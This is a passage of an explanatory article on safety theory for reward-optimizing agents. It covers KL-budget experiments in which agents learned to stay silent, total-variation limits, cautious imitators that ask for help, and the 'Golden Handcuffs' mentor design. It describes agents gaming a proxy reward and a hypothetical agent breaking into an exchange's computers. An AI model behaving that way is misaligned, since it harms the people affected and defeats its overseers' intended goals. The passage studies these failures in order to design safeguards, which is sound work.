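They also retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets. This halved the KL divergence allowed per token, but the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. Once an agent has used the divergence needed to start giving empty replies, a longer conversation only gives it more time to continue. The paper therefore advises developers to think about total KL divergence instead of KL divergence per token. A developer who fixes a per-token limit and then moves from short chats to long tasks raises the total budget, possibly by a factor of hundreds.

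The experiment can't measure the most important distance, which is from the agent to the people who wrote the training text. The paper estimates it by noting that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and that it seems implausible for even one in 22,000 recorded conversations to include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The agent is therefore probably more than 10 nats from the people, even though it stays within 10 nats of the model.

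This argument is sound only for an agent that is always silent. An agent that is silent half the time can stay within 10 nats even if the base model's probability of silence is about one in two billion, and nobody has good intuitions about conversations that rare. The guess is still reasonable, because a model's errors on such behaviour are hard to detect, but the experiment doesn't confirm it.

If complete silence had a base probability above one in 22,000, a 10-nat agent could have stayed silent every time without exceeding its limit. Assuming that training would have found that policy, the probability was lower, which suggests that a 0.01-quantilizer over whole conversations would have been completely silent less than 0.5% of the time.

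The experiment leaves some of the theory untested. The theory requires nearly reward-maximizing policies to have short descriptions, as the profit-seeker does, so that an imitator can't rule them out. Silence was probably the best policy in the experiment, but that isn't why it is simple. Any simple behaviour would have taken few nats, and silence happened to earn a high reward. The paper acknowledges this and says that the base model and the training were both too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. The experiment also included nothing like a new event after which the agent changed course. It does show that 10 or 20 nats can be enough for a lasting change in behaviour, which the theorem can't establish because it contains an unknown constant.

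### Total variation distance is worse

The paper proves that limiting total variation distance, which a designer who distrusts KL divergence might do instead, works badly even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. Total variation distance, called δ in the earlier calculations, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event.

Under a limit on total variation distance, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy. If a policy raised the probability of any other action, moving a little of that added probability to an optimal action would increase the policy's expected score without taking it further from the base, so the original policy wasn't the best.

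With the original ten trading plans, a limit of 0.1 lets the agent move a tenth of its probability from the worst-scoring plans to the crash, so it causes the crash 11% of the time. If it could earn more by breaking into the exchange's computers, it would do that up to 10% of the time, although no trader in the base distribution ever has. A finite KL budget would rule out the break-in, as would a quantilizer.

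### An imitator that underestimates

The paper's proposed fix keeps the KL constraint but replaces the imitator with one that asks for help. That design comes from Cohen and colleagues' earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

That imitator also holds many models of the demonstrator and updates their weights as it observes. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These minimums add up to less than 1 wherever the kept models disagree, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

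Cohen and colleagues illustrate the design with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers 3¹² (about half a million) models of the agent's judgement. For one recommendation, the leading model gave a probability of 22%, while others still in the kept set gave probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Only three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so it needed help with about 4% of recommendations.

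The design restores the link to τ because, if the true demonstrator is among the kept models, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability for any action. In the earlier notation, r is at most 1 and δ is zero. Any policy within b nats of this cautious imitator is then also within b nats of τ, and an action with zero probability under τ has zero probability under the policy. By the same inequality, if a request for help counts as one more action, every other action is at most 1/q times as likely under a quantilizer as under τ.

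The true demonstrator stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. In the restaurant example, with α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, the chance of ever dropping it is at most about five in a billion.

The profit-seeking programs from the proof can no longer do damage in this case. They may still be among the kept models when the index passes 100,000, but the demonstrator's true model is also kept and assigns their schemes probability zero, so the minimum is zero. If sensible models also differ on what to do, the imitator asks the demonstrator. The paper describes the change as a move from "don't do anything you know I would never do" to a stricter rule that also excludes anything the demonstrator *might* never do.

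The inequality is much stronger than the other guarantees. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator over its whole life, but the bound is extremely loose. In the restaurant example, it is informative for a 32,768-step run only if the demonstrator's chance of the event is below one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁹. They call the dependence on α that causes this looseness unfortunate, and they don't know whether it can be improved. The probability that the imitator asks for help falls towards zero, but the proved limit on the number of requests is astronomically larger than the 487 they observed.

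Nobody can yet build the cautious imitator at the scale of a language model, for several reasons:

- It needs the weights of an enormous collection of models, and nobody knows a tractable way to approximate them.
- The collection has to contain the true demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.
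- The designer has to set α well below the starting weight of the true demonstrator, which is unknown.

One shortcut is to train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them gives. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* calls this a possible step in the right direction, but expresses reluctance to endorse it where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Such coverage would be hard to show, because models trained on the same text are likely to make the same mistakes about situations the text never describes, and taking the minimum doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

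Even a perfect version would have drawbacks. If the imitator's probabilities are nearly all zero, there may be no policy close to it, so the optimizer must be free not to act, and somebody must then be available to act instead. The constraint also rules out useful ideas that no demonstrator would have had. The researchers expect decent superhuman performance from such an agent, but not the best possible.

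### Making novelty itself unattractive

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a more recent design without an imitator, an idealized Bayesian agent that maximizes reward nearly all the time. Its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the designer makes it believe that a reward can be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, changing its behavior could raise the agent's rewards only slightly but, as far as it knows, could lower them a great deal. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system, takes over. Mentors also take over at random moments, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

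The design uses the earlier proof to the designer's advantage. Programs that behave normally until an unprecedented event and then do something different also keep some weight in the agent's model of its surroundings, and in some of them the event leads to −L. If those programs have one millionth of the weight, an L of about two million is enough to lower the predicted value to −1 and bring in the mentor.

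Ebtekar and Cohen prove that no event with a short enough description happens for the first time while the optimizing part of the agent is in control. They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor. However, their bound on lost performance grows with the square of L. When L is two million, the bound guarantees nothing until the agent has taken more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

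The protection also differs from a quantilizer's because it covers only the first occurrence of a harmful act. Once a mentor has done something harmful, the theorem no longer limits how often the agent can repeat it. A quantilizer or a cautious imitator would still limit the repetition.

Like Solomonoff induction, the agent cannot be run exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave computable approximations to future work. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach, searching a Bayesian predictor's hypotheses for ones that are cautious but still plausible. It also leaves the steps from theory to working guardrails as open problems.
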